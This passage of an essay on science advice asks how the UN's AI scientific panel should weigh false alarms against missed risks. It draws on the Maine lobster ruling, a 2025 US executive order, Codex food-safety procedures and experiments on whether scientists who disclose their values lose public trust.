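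The disagreement could decide what a panel reports. A panel with a threshold of 1%, which corresponds to *L* = 99, would state the risk if it used the second group's estimate of 4%, but not if it used the first group's estimate of 0.5%. The break-even loss ratios for these estimates are 24 and 199, so the choice between them matters only to people whose own ratio falls in that range. Someone who thinks missing the risk would be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm would state it on either estimate, and someone who thinks it only 10 times as bad would state it on neither.

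That helps only if the two groups are roughly right about the range. They may share a mistake, and the true risk may be far outside that range. The estimates also matter for decisions other than whether to issue a warning. A government that used the higher figure to set its prevention budget would expect eight times the loss it would expect using the lower one.

A defender of forecasting could give the same answer EFSA gave to a similar objection. If experts describe a risk only in words, officials have to guess at a number themselves, at least implicitly, and the experts are better placed to do it. Benford and colleagues add that all scientific judgement is partly subjective, even with good data. By EFSA's reasoning, a government that spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe already treats it as very improbable, and it would do better to hear experts' estimates.

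This answer is strong when the experts know something relevant that officials do not. Benford and colleagues themselves require some relevant evidence before assessors give a probability. Experts know more than ministers about how AI agents attack computers, but it is much less clear that they know more about the chance of extinction by 2100. Readers could mistake "4%" in an official report for a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against probabilities of extinction than against AI forecasts in general.

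### Intervals and strength of knowledge

Experts who distrust a single number can give an interval. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* suggests comparing the ends of the interval with familiar events. For example, an evaluator who gives an interval of 25% to 50% thinks the outcome is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as getting heads in one toss.

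Panels can also combine rough estimates. Suppose a panel judges that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1,000 criminal groups will use AI agents next year, and less than a 5% chance that these groups will average more than 20 successful attacks each. The total number of successful attacks can exceed 20,000 only if one or both of these happen, so the probability of that is below 15%. Benford and colleagues use this method for contaminants in food, and it works even if the two quantities are related. Its weakness is that the limits add up, so ten estimates of "less than 10%" give a combined limit of 100%, which is uninformative.

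*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* also recommends rating the knowledge behind a probability as strong, moderate or weak. A weak rating can reflect scarce data rather than poor work by the assessors. According to the paper, there is some consensus among risk scientists that probabilities are more informative and trustworthy with such ratings than with other judgements of uncertainty.

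The rating helps a minister decide whether to wait for more research, since an estimate based on weak knowledge is more likely to change. But she can't use it to choose which end of an interval to act on, because that depends on how she weighs the two errors. She might also take "weak" as a reason to ignore the risk, so the panel should add that the true danger could be greater or smaller than its estimate.

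AI researchers do not yet supply much of what such ratings need. In the same paper's review of tests for unfairness in AI hiring tools, only one of 21 common metrics could express uncertainty as a probability. Researchers in that review reported results with no estimate of how much they might vary 75% of the time. Hiring is relatively easy to test, so a panel should expect even less material on loss of control.

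### Which questions suit probabilities alone

| Question | What could check the answer | What the panel should report |
|---|---|---|
| Will Japan's privacy regulator receive more than 5,000 reports of unauthorised access next year? | The regulator's count | A probability |
| Have AI agents raised the rate of successful cyberattacks? | Studies of similar targets with and without such attacks | An interval and a strength-of-knowledge rating |
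| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | Nothing, until it is too late | The spread of expert estimates, or "unknown", and why the panel included the risk |

A panel can safely report a probability alone for questions like the first, because the event is well defined, forecasters can learn from their mistakes, and each reader can apply her own threshold. Many questions about AI's abilities, use and costs over the next year or two are like this.

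For the question about cyberattacks, an interval such as "50% to 70%, moderate knowledge" would serve most ministries better than a bare finding.

Extinction is the risk least suited to being reported only as a probability. A single figure would suggest knowledge that nobody has, but leaving the risk out would suggest that it is negligible. A panel that includes the risk without a reliable probability should therefore say which error it was trying to avoid.

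## Would choosing an error weighting make the panel political?

If a panel says which error it was trying to avoid, critics may object that governments asked for science and were given the panel's values. The UN's AI panel describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political", and its reports must inform policy without prescribing it. Choosing a weighting can seem to breach both conditions, because how bad a false alarm is depends on what governments would do in response. If the invented jobs panel counts a damaging tax on automation among the harms of a false alarm, it has passed judgement on the tax.

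The panel can't avoid using an evidence threshold, because every finding it states or withholds has met or missed one. But it can avoid telling governments to adopt that threshold. "We state risks that we consider more likely than not" describes how the panel writes its reports, whereas "Governments should act on risks that are more likely than not" is a policy recommendation. Giving the break-even loss ratio is even safer, because it is calculated from the probability and doesn't depend on the members' preferences.

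### Bargaining and voting

Governments might also haggle over the weighting, as they already have over the panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to be able to give the panel some administrative and procedural guidance, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that when the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia.

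Countries that argue over nominations would probably argue over loss ratios. A country with large AI companies might accept a low evidence threshold for findings about cyberattacks in return for a high one for findings about market concentration. The two ratios would then reflect the deal rather than the harms.

But governments also bargain over reports that contain no weightings. They approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues call this the climate panel's sharpest independence problem. A government that dislikes a finding about its own industry can press for "may" instead of "will". If it had to argue about a general evidence threshold before anyone had drafted the findings, it would be less sure which threshold suited it. This would only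 partly protect the report, because a country with a big AI industry can guess which way many findings will go. The AI panel also has full discretion over its content, so a formal negotiation over weightings would give governments influence they do not have now.

Members who agree about the evidence may also disagree about values, as four of the 12 did on the jobs panel. If they never discuss how to weight errors, their voting rule determines the weighting. Suppose the UN panel's 40 members always agree on how probable a finding is, and each votes to state it if that probability is above a personal threshold. The threshold is 30% for 10 members, 50% for 12, 70% for 10 and 90% for 8.

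| Votes needed to state a finding | Bar that results | How bad a false alarm is, compared with a missed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 21 of 40 | 50% | equally bad |
| 30 of 40 | 70% | 2.3 times as bad |
| 40 of 40 | 90% | 9 times as bad |

The members' views are the same in every row. A panel that waits for wide agreement before it states a risk treats false alarms as the worse error, even if most members don't. It will also be slower to state that a risk is absent, so it will say less overall. The UN panel says its preliminary report reflects a broad consensus but doesn't say how many members must agree. Tucker and colleagues want it to publish that number, along with minority positions. That would be useful, but readers would also need to know each member's evidence threshold to work out the weighting.

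### Would opponents dismiss everything?

If the panel had declared an *L* of 4, an AI company that disliked the finding on cyberattacks could call the panel alarmist and reject the whole report without saying anything about cyberattacks.

Critics do much the same even when the panel declares no weighting. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* traces one of the panel's definitions to co-chair Yoshua Bengio's "x-risk orientation", meaning his concern with existential risk. With no declared weighting to consult, the critic inferred the panel's values from Bengio's reputation. Other members may weigh the errors differently from him, but they have no published statement to cite.

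An undeclared weighting is therefore no less political than a declared one, and it is harder to challenge because a critic must first show that it exists. That difficulty is an advantage for the panel, and an American agency that did declare its weighting lost in court.

### The lobster case

The National Marine Fisheries Service licenses fishing in US federal waters. Under the Endangered Species Act, its protected-species specialists must give an opinion on whether a fishery is "not likely" to jeopardise the survival of a species such as the North Atlantic right whale. About 368 of these whales remained in a recent count, and many die after becoming entangled in fishing gear.

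Of the whale deaths and serious injuries from entanglement between 2010 and 2018, the Service could trace only two to the United States. It could not tell which country's gear had caused most of the others, and it believed that most deaths went unrecorded. It announced that when the data left a range of values, it would generally pick the one that led to "conclusions of higher, rather than lower, risk", to give the whales the "benefit of the doubt". It attributed half of the untraced deaths and half of the unrecorded ones to US fisheries, and concluded that lobster and Jonah crab fishing in federal waters killed about 46 whales a decade. It cleared the fisheries only by assuming that new restrictions would reduce the deaths. It estimated that the first restrictions would cost lobstermen $50 million to $90 million over six years.

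The Service also admitted that its forecasts "very likely" overestimated the chance that the whale population would decline, which gives a rough idea of its weighting. Suppose an assessor reports a figure that has a 90% chance of being too high. Raising it by one unit has a 90% chance of worsening an overestimate and a 10% chance of reducing an underestimate. These effects balance only if each unit of underestimate is nine times as bad as a unit of overestimate. If the Service meant "very likely" as the climate panel does, at least 90%, it treated underestimating the chance of decline as at least nine times as bad as overestimating it.

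The lobstermen sued, and in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, Ginsburg (2023) ruled for a federal appeals court that the Service may not resolve uncertainty this way. The Act uses the word "likely", which the court took to mean more likely than not. On that reading, Congress had already set a bar of 50%, and the Service had no authority to lower it. Ginsburg wrote that when Congress wants caution it says so, as in the Clean Air Act, which requires "an adequate margin of safety".

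The Service had claimed that Congress asked it to give species the benefit of the doubt, citing half a sentence in a 1979 conference report, and had never defended this as its own policy. A few years earlier it had agreed that nothing in the Act required worst-case assumptions, and it did not acknowledge the change. Ginsburg added that there are worst cases on every side, because closing a fishery destroys jobs and poverty damages health. In Ginsburg's view, it was not the specialists' place "to pick whales over people", because they were acting as scientific consultants.

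This was a legitimate way to correct a weighting. The lobstermen could see what the Service had done, a court explained why it rejected it, and Congress could still order more caution. While the appeal was pending, Congress had already deemed the first restrictions sufficient until the end of 2028.

The ruling still left the Service with a weighting. Ginsburg wrote that when the Service cannot attach even rough probabilities to the possible outcomes, it must disregard the effect, because its own rules count only effects that are "reasonably certain to occur". So if nobody can estimate a fishery's effect on whales, the Service treats the fishery as having none. This guards against false alarms but makes missed risks more likely, as does the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of treating untested chemicals as harmless.

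Opinion on the ruling divided predictably. In the State of Maine's *Court Decision a Major Win for Maine’s Lobster Industry*, officials whose department had joined the lawsuit said the Service had "distorted the science". *Turning Tides*, a law-journal article, argues that the ruling stops the Service from using predictive models to judge whether a species is in jeopardy. That seems too strong, since Ginsburg expected the Service to keep making predictions and promised deference to those it made without a presumption.

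### What the Service lost by being open

The ruling's treatment of the remedy should worry supporters of declarations, because a cynical official would conclude from it that leaving a presumption unstated is safer. The Service argued that its conclusions could stand even if the court ignored the presumption. Ginsburg replied that the Service had announced the presumption at the outset, so all of its assumptions were "tainted" and nobody could know what it would otherwise have assumed. He allowed that the half-and-half split of deaths might have been reasonable enough to survive on its own. If the Service had chosen the same split and called it its best scientific judgement, it might well have won.

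The better lesson is to keep the weighting separate from the estimates, which the Service had not done. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20 whales die in a decade from gear of unknown origin, and that the species is in jeopardy if US fisheries cause more than eight of those deaths. The evidence suggests they cause six, with a 25% chance that the true number is above eight. An assessor who gives whales the benefit of the doubt might write "ten deaths, so the species is in jeopardy". A judge who objects to the weighting then has to reject the figure of ten, and can't tell from the report that the best estimate was six.

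The assessor could instead write "Our best estimate is six. There is a 25% chance that the number is above eight, and we report jeopardy when that chance exceeds 10%." A judge who reads the law as "more likely than not" can then replace 10% with 50% and conclude that the species is not in jeopardy, without changing the biological estimates. If an AI panel reports its probabilities separately from its threshold, its opponents can likewise apply a different threshold, and it is harder for them to claim that the panel's choice of threshold biased the rest of its assessment.

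This only works if members report the probability honestly. Those who fear a missed risk could still nudge the 25% upwards, which is the direct role for values that Douglas ruled out.

### The 2025 order

In May 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order on how federal agencies use science. The order cites the lobster case as an example of agencies using scientific information in a "highly misleading" way. A supporter of declarations would welcome much of the order. Employees must document uncertainties, including how these carry through their models, and be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are. Agencies must also publish the data and models behind influential findings, with some exceptions.

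Under the order, officials should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or where the assumptions are "otherwise pertinent" to the decision. Anyone can check from a scenario's probability whether it is highly unlikely, but whether it is overly precautionary depends on how much precaution is right, and the order gives no standard for that. Someone who considers a missed risk and a false alarm equally bad would find a scenario with a 5% probability too remote, but someone who considers the missed risk 50 times as bad would count any scenario above about 2%.

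The order contains no matching limit on overly optimistic assumptions. It therefore protects more against false alarms than against missed risks, although the exceptions are broad enough to let a careful agency plan for a dam failure. It also applies the lesson of the lobster case to agencies working under many statutes, although the court had found only that one statute did not authorise one agency's presumption.

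Enforcement is the more troubling part. Each agency head must put a "senior appointee" in charge of investigating alleged violations, meaning someone appointed by the president or holding another senior post outside the career civil service. The appointee's process can lead to corrections of scientific information, and the appointee may refer employees for discipline if they have also broken the agency's own policy. Unless the law provides otherwise, this process is the only way to pursue an alleged violation.

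Marlo Lewis, whose comment appears in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, called the order "a sea-change in national policy" and welcomed it as an answer to the many published results that other researchers can't reproduce. Barbati-Dajches (2025), in *Trump's Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics*, called it a smoke screen for a political agenda. Lewis's institute could point out that the order tells agencies to consider dissenting views and to protect employees who hold them. But those protections are in a section on agencies' integrity policies, and a political appointee still runs the process that decides who has broken the rules.

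An elected government is entitled to decide how cautious its agencies should be, and it is better to do so in public. The danger is that an appointee who has already seen an unwelcome result could declare its assumptions overly precautionary and have the result corrected. The order's wording allows this, though that does not prove that anyone has done it.

So by stating its weighting openly, the Service allowed it to be legitimately corrected in court, and then helped the White House justify a system that could give political appointees control over the science. But stating a rule publicly can also restrain appointees. If an agency had announced that it would consider any scenario with a probability above 5%, an appointee who wanted to remove one at 8% would have to reject that rule openly. Without a stated rule, the appointee could simply call the scenario excessive.

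### If the panel chooses

The UN panel's members know the evidence and could agree on a weighting quickly, but they would also have to apply it across all their work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written while governments were still negotiating, proposed letting working groups release preliminary drafts on their own approval. Groups with that freedom might use a threshold of 50% for cyberattacks and 80% for jobs without anyone deciding that the thresholds should differ. The shorter thematic briefs pose a similar problem, since Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. A panel might reasonably accept a lower threshold in a brief about an urgent danger, but it would need to tell readers.

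The panel would find it hard to justify choosing an error weighting on other people's behalf. According to the United Nations, its members come from universities, companies, civil society and the technical community. The General Assembly appointed them for their expertise, not to represent the public's view of which mistakes are worse.

People already dispute whether the panel is independent enough to be trusted with such choices. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. The panel received money or in-kind support from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues, who describe the fund as rooted in technology-sector wealth, complain that the panel has not published the amounts, the conditions or its members' interests, but they stress that this is not evidence of capture. In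 September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses.

A declared weighting would feed these suspicions whichever way it leaned. Critics would point to the members from technology companies if the panel said false alarms were worse, and to the members who have built careers on warning about AI if it said missed risks were worse. A few votes could also change the panel's bar. In the voting example, 22 members have a bar of 50% or less, so a simple majority produces a bar of 50%. If any four of the members at exactly 50% moved to 70%, the panel's bar would rise to 70%.

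That is a good argument for stricter rules on conflicts of interest, but a poor one for leaving the weighting undeclared, because the same four members would still vote on the findings. Tucker and colleagues propose a standing committee with rules for when members must step aside. They also want governments to pool their contributions, so that nobody can link one donor to one report, and they want every member's declaration of interests published. The European Medicines Agency already keeps a searchable database of such declarations, whereas the climate panel's are confidential. These measures would make a weighting chosen by the panel more credible, but they could not make 40 experts representative.

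The panel's staffing also raises a question about political influence, because its secretariat belongs to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy mandate. Oweke reports that governments had preferred to draw on a wider group of UN bodies. The panel responds that the people who help with drafting report to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration. That arrangement should keep an official from quietly changing "is" to "may", but it would work better if the panel had a written evidence threshold that members could check the draft against.

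### If governments choose in advance

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, has a procedure that keeps this choice away from the scientists who assess risks for it. Those scientists sit on expert bodies run by two UN agencies, and government representatives on the commission and its committees decide what to do about the risks. Under the commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis*, adopted in 2003, the representatives must write a "risk assessment policy" before an assessment begins, after consulting the scientists and other interested parties. The scientists then record their assumptions, uncertainties and minority opinions, and the representatives are responsible for determining how the uncertainty affects their decision.

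Codex does not require the policy to include a loss ratio, but one would fit naturally there. For AI, governments might set a lower evidence threshold for irreversible harms than for others. The panel would apply this rule without having to defend it, and because governments would have set it in advance, they could not easily change it to suppress a particular finding. The lobster case would have gone better if Congress had stated how much benefit of the doubt to give the whales and left the biology to the Service.

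Unlike the climate and biodiversity panels, the UN's AI panel has no plenary, a meeting of all member governments that sets the rules of procedure. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so the resolution that created it leaves open who should write its rules. Oweke concludes that the job falls to the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs.

The members have also promised not to accept instructions from any government. A general evidence threshold that all governments agreed on in advance would hardly be an instruction about what to find, but a request from one government to raise the threshold for findings about its own companies plainly would be. The panel could easily accept a request from member states to report which findings would meet a 90% threshold, because it has offered to take on new tasks they set. European officials can similarly ask the European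 Food Safety Authority for results at several levels of certainty.

Codex also has an easier task, because its scientists advise a single commission that will set a single standard. Any evidence threshold that nearly 200 governments accepted for the AI panel would probably be a compromise that few of them would have chosen for themselves. The threshold would also need frequent revision. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual 31st Edition* updates its principles for pesticide residues to remove outdated content, and AI changes much faster than pesticides do.

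Whoever chooses the weighting, one Codex rule would be worth copying. When there is evidence of a health risk but the data are insufficient, the commission should not write a standard but may issue something weaker, such as a code of practice. An AI panel's equivalent would be a separate list of risks worth investigating.

### If the public chooses

Ordinary people will bear most of the harm from both errors, so the UN could ask them which one they would rather the panel made. It might select 100 people by lot from different regions and let them question experts for several days before they answer. Most people can answer a question like "Would you accept four false warnings about jobs to avoid missing one real loss?" after some thought, even if they don't understand loss ratios.

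The panel's funders would have no influence on the result and governments would have little, but it would be imprecise. If the world's population were evenly divided on that question, random groups of 100 would often split 55 to 45, so a narrow majority would mean very little. Whoever wrote the questions and picked the experts would also have a lot of influence. Someone who had just heard about hackers emptying a bank might choose a different ratio from someone who had heard about a town losing its main employer to needless regulation. And a panel that reports every year could not convene such a group for each new topic.

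The group would be more useful for showing how widely reasonable people differ than for producing one number. If almost everyone chose a ratio between 1/2 and 10, the panel would know which weightings to cover in its tables, and critics could no longer say the members had picked the range to suit themselves.

### If nobody chooses

The panel could also publish a table of results under several weightings instead of choosing one. This suits its mandate best, because it prescribes nothing to any government. Members would not have to vote on which errors are worse, and governments would have little to bargain over.

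Governments would no doubt pick the column that suited them, just as they already quote the experts they like. But with a table, they would have to reveal how they weighed the two errors. A minister who dismissed a 60% probability that AI agents had raised the rate of successful cyberattacks would show that she considered missing a real rise at most two-thirds as bad as a false alarm, and her opponents could ask her to justify that.

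Even so, the panel still has to choose what goes in its headlines, which can't set out results in columns. Tucker and colleagues ask why the preliminary report gives so much space to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risk, and so much less to the harms that existing systems spread across society. They observe that these priorities match the research of some of the panel's best-known members, and that readers can't tell whether the panel judged these topics the most important or merely reflected its own membership. The same doubt would apply to any finding the panel put in the summary ahead of others.

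A table also can't help with a risk that has no usable probability, such as human extinction. Under Ginsburg's rule for whales, the panel would leave extinction out, but in September the panel included it. Somebody has to pick a default for such cases, and governments have the best claim to do so because the choice depends on how much unquantified danger they want to hear about. They could set the default in one sentence, such as "Report any harm that could kill millions of people, even if you cannot estimate its likelihood, and say that you cannot."

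Until governments agree on that sentence, the panel will have to choose for itself. It could use several weightings for its main findings, adopt a single evidence threshold for its headlines after consulting governments and the public, and publish the weightings and the threshold before drafting starts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has little time to do this, because it is preparing its next annual report for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

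## Do people trust scientists less when they disclose their values?

A panel that publishes how it weighs errors might lose trust it deserved. Stephen John, the philosopher who replied to Betz about the climate panel, argues in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018) that scientists have no basic duty to be open, transparent, sincere or honest, and that it is politically dangerous to think they do.

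Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, sets out how disclosing values could make people trust scientists less. People who rely on a scientific claim assume that they should accept whatever meets scientists' standards of evidence, and that scientific institutions work well enough for scientists to assert only claims that meet those standards. Sceptics usually doubt the second assumption. People test it by comparing what they see of scientists with their own idea of good science, which is often mistaken. If they think good scientists keep values out of their work, a scientist who admits to treating some errors as worse than others will look like a bad one, and they may reject a claim they ought to accept.

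John's main example is "Climategate". In 2009, emails between climate scientists became public, and one email mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". Closer inspection found nothing like fraud, but many people who read the emails thought they showed it.

John would therefore let scientists "well-lead" the public, the benevolent counterpart of misleading it. They would try to give people the soundest beliefs, even if that meant hiding uncertainties. For example, the hypothetical jobs panel could state that AI had cut entry-level employment without disclosing its eight-to-four vote on how to weigh the errors.

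Moore recalls a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. His main objection is that well-leading works only on people who already trust the experts and don't know what the experts are doing. That is still a large audience, since *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) found that most people in most countries trust scientists. But a panel with 40 members and a secretariat could hardly count on keeping its weighting secret, and people who discovered it would have good reason to distrust the panel.

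Moore also points out that people rarely judge experts without help. Most rely on journalists, campaigners or politicians who have looked into the matter for them, as a British parliamentary committee did after Climategate. Ministers likewise have advisers who can explain what a loss ratio is.

Openness may have another drawback, which Moore illustrates with the economist Andrea Prat's work on fund managers. Managers who have to explain their strategy to clients may pass over better investments for ones that look sensible. A panel that had to publish how it weighs the two errors might likewise call them equally bad because that sounds fair, even if its members thought missing a catastrophe was far worse.

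To decide between John and Moore, researchers would have to measure how much trust a panel loses by disclosing its weighting and how much it loses if someone else reveals it. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by half a point on a seven-point scale and exposure lowers it by two points. Concealment then loses less trust on average only if the chance of exposure is below 0.5/2, or 25%.

Researchers would also have to find out whether people were right to lose trust. Someone who considers a false alarm four times as bad as a missed risk should rely less on the jobs finding once she learns that the panel weighted the errors equally, but she has no reason to doubt the panel's estimate of 60%.

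### The scientist who stated his priorities

Most of the direct evidence comes from one experimental design. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, paid 494 American adults to read about a fictional scientist, Dr Riley Spence, and look at the last slide of his talk on bisphenol A (BPA). BPA, a chemical in plastic bottles and the linings of food cans, can interfere with hormones.

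Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it does not. Some slides did not mention values, some began by stating that economic growth should be a top national priority, and others began by saying the same of public health. Participants first said whether they would favour growth or health if the two conflicted, and then each saw one of the six versions, chosen at random.

Participants then rated Spence on two seven-point scales. One averaged their ratings of seven qualities, such as competence and honesty. The other averaged their trust in him to do seven things, such as telling Congress clearly about uncertainties or reaching conclusions independent of his political values. Anyone who has just announced a political priority is likely to score low on the item about independence.

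Participants trusted Spence 0.89 points less when he said he favoured growth, and 0.46 points less when he said he favoured health, than when he said nothing about his values. Their ratings of his qualities fell by 0.75 and 0.31 respectively. His conclusion had a larger effect on trust, which was 1.33 points higher when he found that BPA was harmful.

The next table breaks down the changes in trust by what the reader favoured and whether Spence's conclusion suited his stated value. A conclusion of no harm suits someone who favours growth, and a conclusion of harm suits someone who favours health. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

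| Reader favours | Spence favours | Conclusion suits his value | Conclusion runs against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Growth | −1.01* | +0.10 |
| Growth | Health | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Health | Health | −0.92* | −0.19 |
| Health | Growth | −1.64* | −0.67* |

Readers who shared Spence's value still trusted him less for disclosing it when his conclusion suited that value. When his conclusion went against the value, they trusted him about as much as if he had not disclosed it. No group trusted him significantly more for disclosing a value. These comparisons are shaky because only about 30 growth-minded readers saw each version of the slide.

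Readers have some reason to discount a conclusion that suits the person who reached it. They also learn less from a finding stated without a probability if the panel's evidence threshold is low, so a panel that declares a low threshold and then announces many risks should expect readers to give each announcement less weight. Stating the probability beside each finding would remove this second reason for discounting.

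In a second experiment, with 482 other people, Spence recommended stronger or weaker regulation of BPA. Trust in him fell by 1.05 points when he disclosed that he favoured growth, and by 0.27 points when he disclosed that he favoured health, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. People may mind some values less when a scientist is giving policy advice. That would not help the UN's AI panel, which is not allowed to prescribe policy.

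### The replication

In *Values disclosures and trust in science*, Hicks and Lobato (2022) repeated the first experiment in October 2021 with 988 American adults. They used the same slides but recruited participants through a different site. Participants rated Spence's trustworthiness on an established questionnaire of 14 pairs of words, such as "competent" and "incompetent".

Spence scored an average of 4.94 out of 7 when he disclosed a value and 5.05 when he did not. After adjusting for his conclusion, the difference was 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with effects from a loss of about 0.28 points to a gain of 0.04. A small loss is therefore possible, but one as large as the original is unlikely. The average loss for the two values was about 0.5 on the 2017 scale most like this questionnaire.

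Which value Spence disclosed made more difference. Participants rated him about 0.6 points higher when he favoured health than when he favoured growth. If that gap held across the whole sample, favouring health would have raised his rating by roughly 0.2 points compared with silence, and favouring growth would have lowered it by roughly 0.4. An average effect near zero can therefore include a gain for a popular value and a loss for an unpopular one. As in 2017, his conclusion had the largest effect, and a finding of harm raised his rating by 0.99.

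Hicks and Lobato found no sign that sharing Spence's value mattered once they controlled for which value it was. When they analysed the 2017 data the same way, the estimated benefit of shared values was 0.29 points, which was also not significant, but the penalty for disclosure remained. None of their hypotheses concerned conclusions that ran against Spence's values, so they neither confirmed nor undermined that part of the original study.

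Hicks and Lobato suggest that the pandemic may have accustomed people to scientists who speak up for public health. That is plausible, but the two studies also had different participants. Neither sample was typical of the country, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by 574 to 248 in the second. BPA also draws much less public controversy than climate change, the subject of John's argument. Hicks and Lobato conclude that disclosure might reduce trust on some subjects and increase it on others.

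A survey casts some doubt on John's premise. In *Developing Measures of Public Perceptions of Values in Science*, Hicks, Lobato and two colleagues report that Americans' belief in value-free science is not correlated with their general trust in science. If people trusted science because they thought it was free of values, those who think so should trust it more. The survey did not test how these people respond when a particular scientist discloses a value, and they might still react badly.

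### Admitting doubt

A declaration would also reveal how unsure a panel is. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of admitting uncertainty in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Participants read short reports containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some reports gave only the figure, some added a range, and some added a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

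The table shows the pooled changes in trust, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how much people's ratings vary).

| Added to the figure | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence about uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range has a negligible effect on trust in the source. People who disliked immigration trusted immigration figures less, but reacted to the uncertainty no differently from anyone else. In a fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw an article about unemployment. Giving the rate as "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" did not measurably reduce their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

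*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) also found, among 10,519 people in 12 countries, that giving a range around a COVID-19 statistic did not reduce trust in its source, whereas merely stating that the figure was uncertain could. A second study in the paper, of 2,309 people in Britain, found the same for ranges around projections of future deaths, which are more like an AI panel's forecasts. A panel would therefore do better to print "60% (range 50% to 70%)" than to write that considerable uncertainty remains.

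The results of more recent trials are less consistent. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States. Adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made Norwegians trust the information less, but the effect on Americans was smaller and not statistically significant.

The best evidence for Moore's view is an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines by Batteux and colleagues, described by Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*. When participants learned that the vaccines worked less well than a government representative had told them, they generally trusted the representative less. Their trust fell less if the representative had admitted uncertainty at the start. This suggests that early openness protects trust, but being too confident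 about a fact is different from concealing a value.

In a Canadian experiment covered by their review, people read about an uncertain risk from a fictional microbe in tap water. They trusted the government marginally more when it treated the microbe as a potential risk and recommended precautions. This result and Spence's higher ratings when he found harm both hint that the public may forgive false alarms more readily than missed risks.

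The other result suggests that publishing dissent could reduce trust. Conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer reduced people's trust in scientists, especially when researchers or their findings disagreed. Readers might react the same way to the jobs panel's eight-to-four vote, even though all 12 members accepted the 60%. But one study found that agreement among experts reduced support for a policy among people who already distrusted scientists, perhaps because it looked like collusion.

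Disclosing conflicts of interest has also had mixed effects. *Political polarization of trust in science* (Hyde, 2026) cites one study that associated American doctors' disclosures with a fall in trust, and another in which patients sometimes took a disclosure as a sign of honesty or expertise and trusted the doctor more. Hyde attributes both results to mistaken expectations and wants schools to teach how science works, including its limits. He admits there is little evidence yet for his account.

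### From one scientist to a panel

A panel could lose less trust than Spence did, or more. His slide named a political priority and gave a conclusion, but did not explain how one affected the other, so a suspicious reader could easily conclude that he had found what he wanted to find. The jobs panel's declaration would keep the 60% separate from the 50% bar, but a reader who missed this distinction might notice only that the panel had brought politics into its report.

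Spence also spoke for himself, whereas a panel would publish a rule that bound all its members. People may be less suspicious of a rule than of a personal preference, particularly if the panel adopted it before seeing the evidence. Or they may see the rule as official policy that nobody elected the panel to make. None of these experiments tested either reaction.

The readers would be different too. Ministers and their advisers are used to reports from bodies with known leanings, and many could work out what a 50% threshold means. But a minister might understand the declaration and still quote it to discredit a finding she disliked. Laboratory ratings of trust do not measure that danger.

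A panel that stays silent about its values may not benefit as Spence did. Participants knew almost nothing else about him, but critics of the UN's AI panel already infer its values from its co-chair's reputation. An opinion article in Scientific American argues that people can more easily attribute bad moral values to scientists who don't state their own.

Trust ratings may also be a poor guide to what people do. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* (2025) pooled data from 3,761 people in experiments that raised trust in science. Participants became no more willing to wear masks, keep their distance, wash their hands or get vaccinated. A small fall in trust might likewise not change how a government uses a report.

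### How to test a declaration

Hicks and Lobato suggest that future experiments attribute claims to institutions and ask whether people accept the claims. To test a declaration this way, researchers could give each person one of four versions of a two-page brief on entry-level jobs from an AI panel.

| Version | What the brief contains |
|---|---|
| Finding | "AI has reduced entry-level employment." |
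| Finding and value | The same finding, and "Protecting young workers should be a top priority." |
| Probability | "There is a 60% probability that AI has reduced entry-level employment." |
| Declaration | The finding, the 60%, the 50% bar, and the panel's reasons for weighting the errors equally |

Comparing the first two versions would show whether people penalise a panel as they penalised Spence in the 2017 study. Comparing the last two would show what the finding and its rule add to, or take away from, a probability given on its own.

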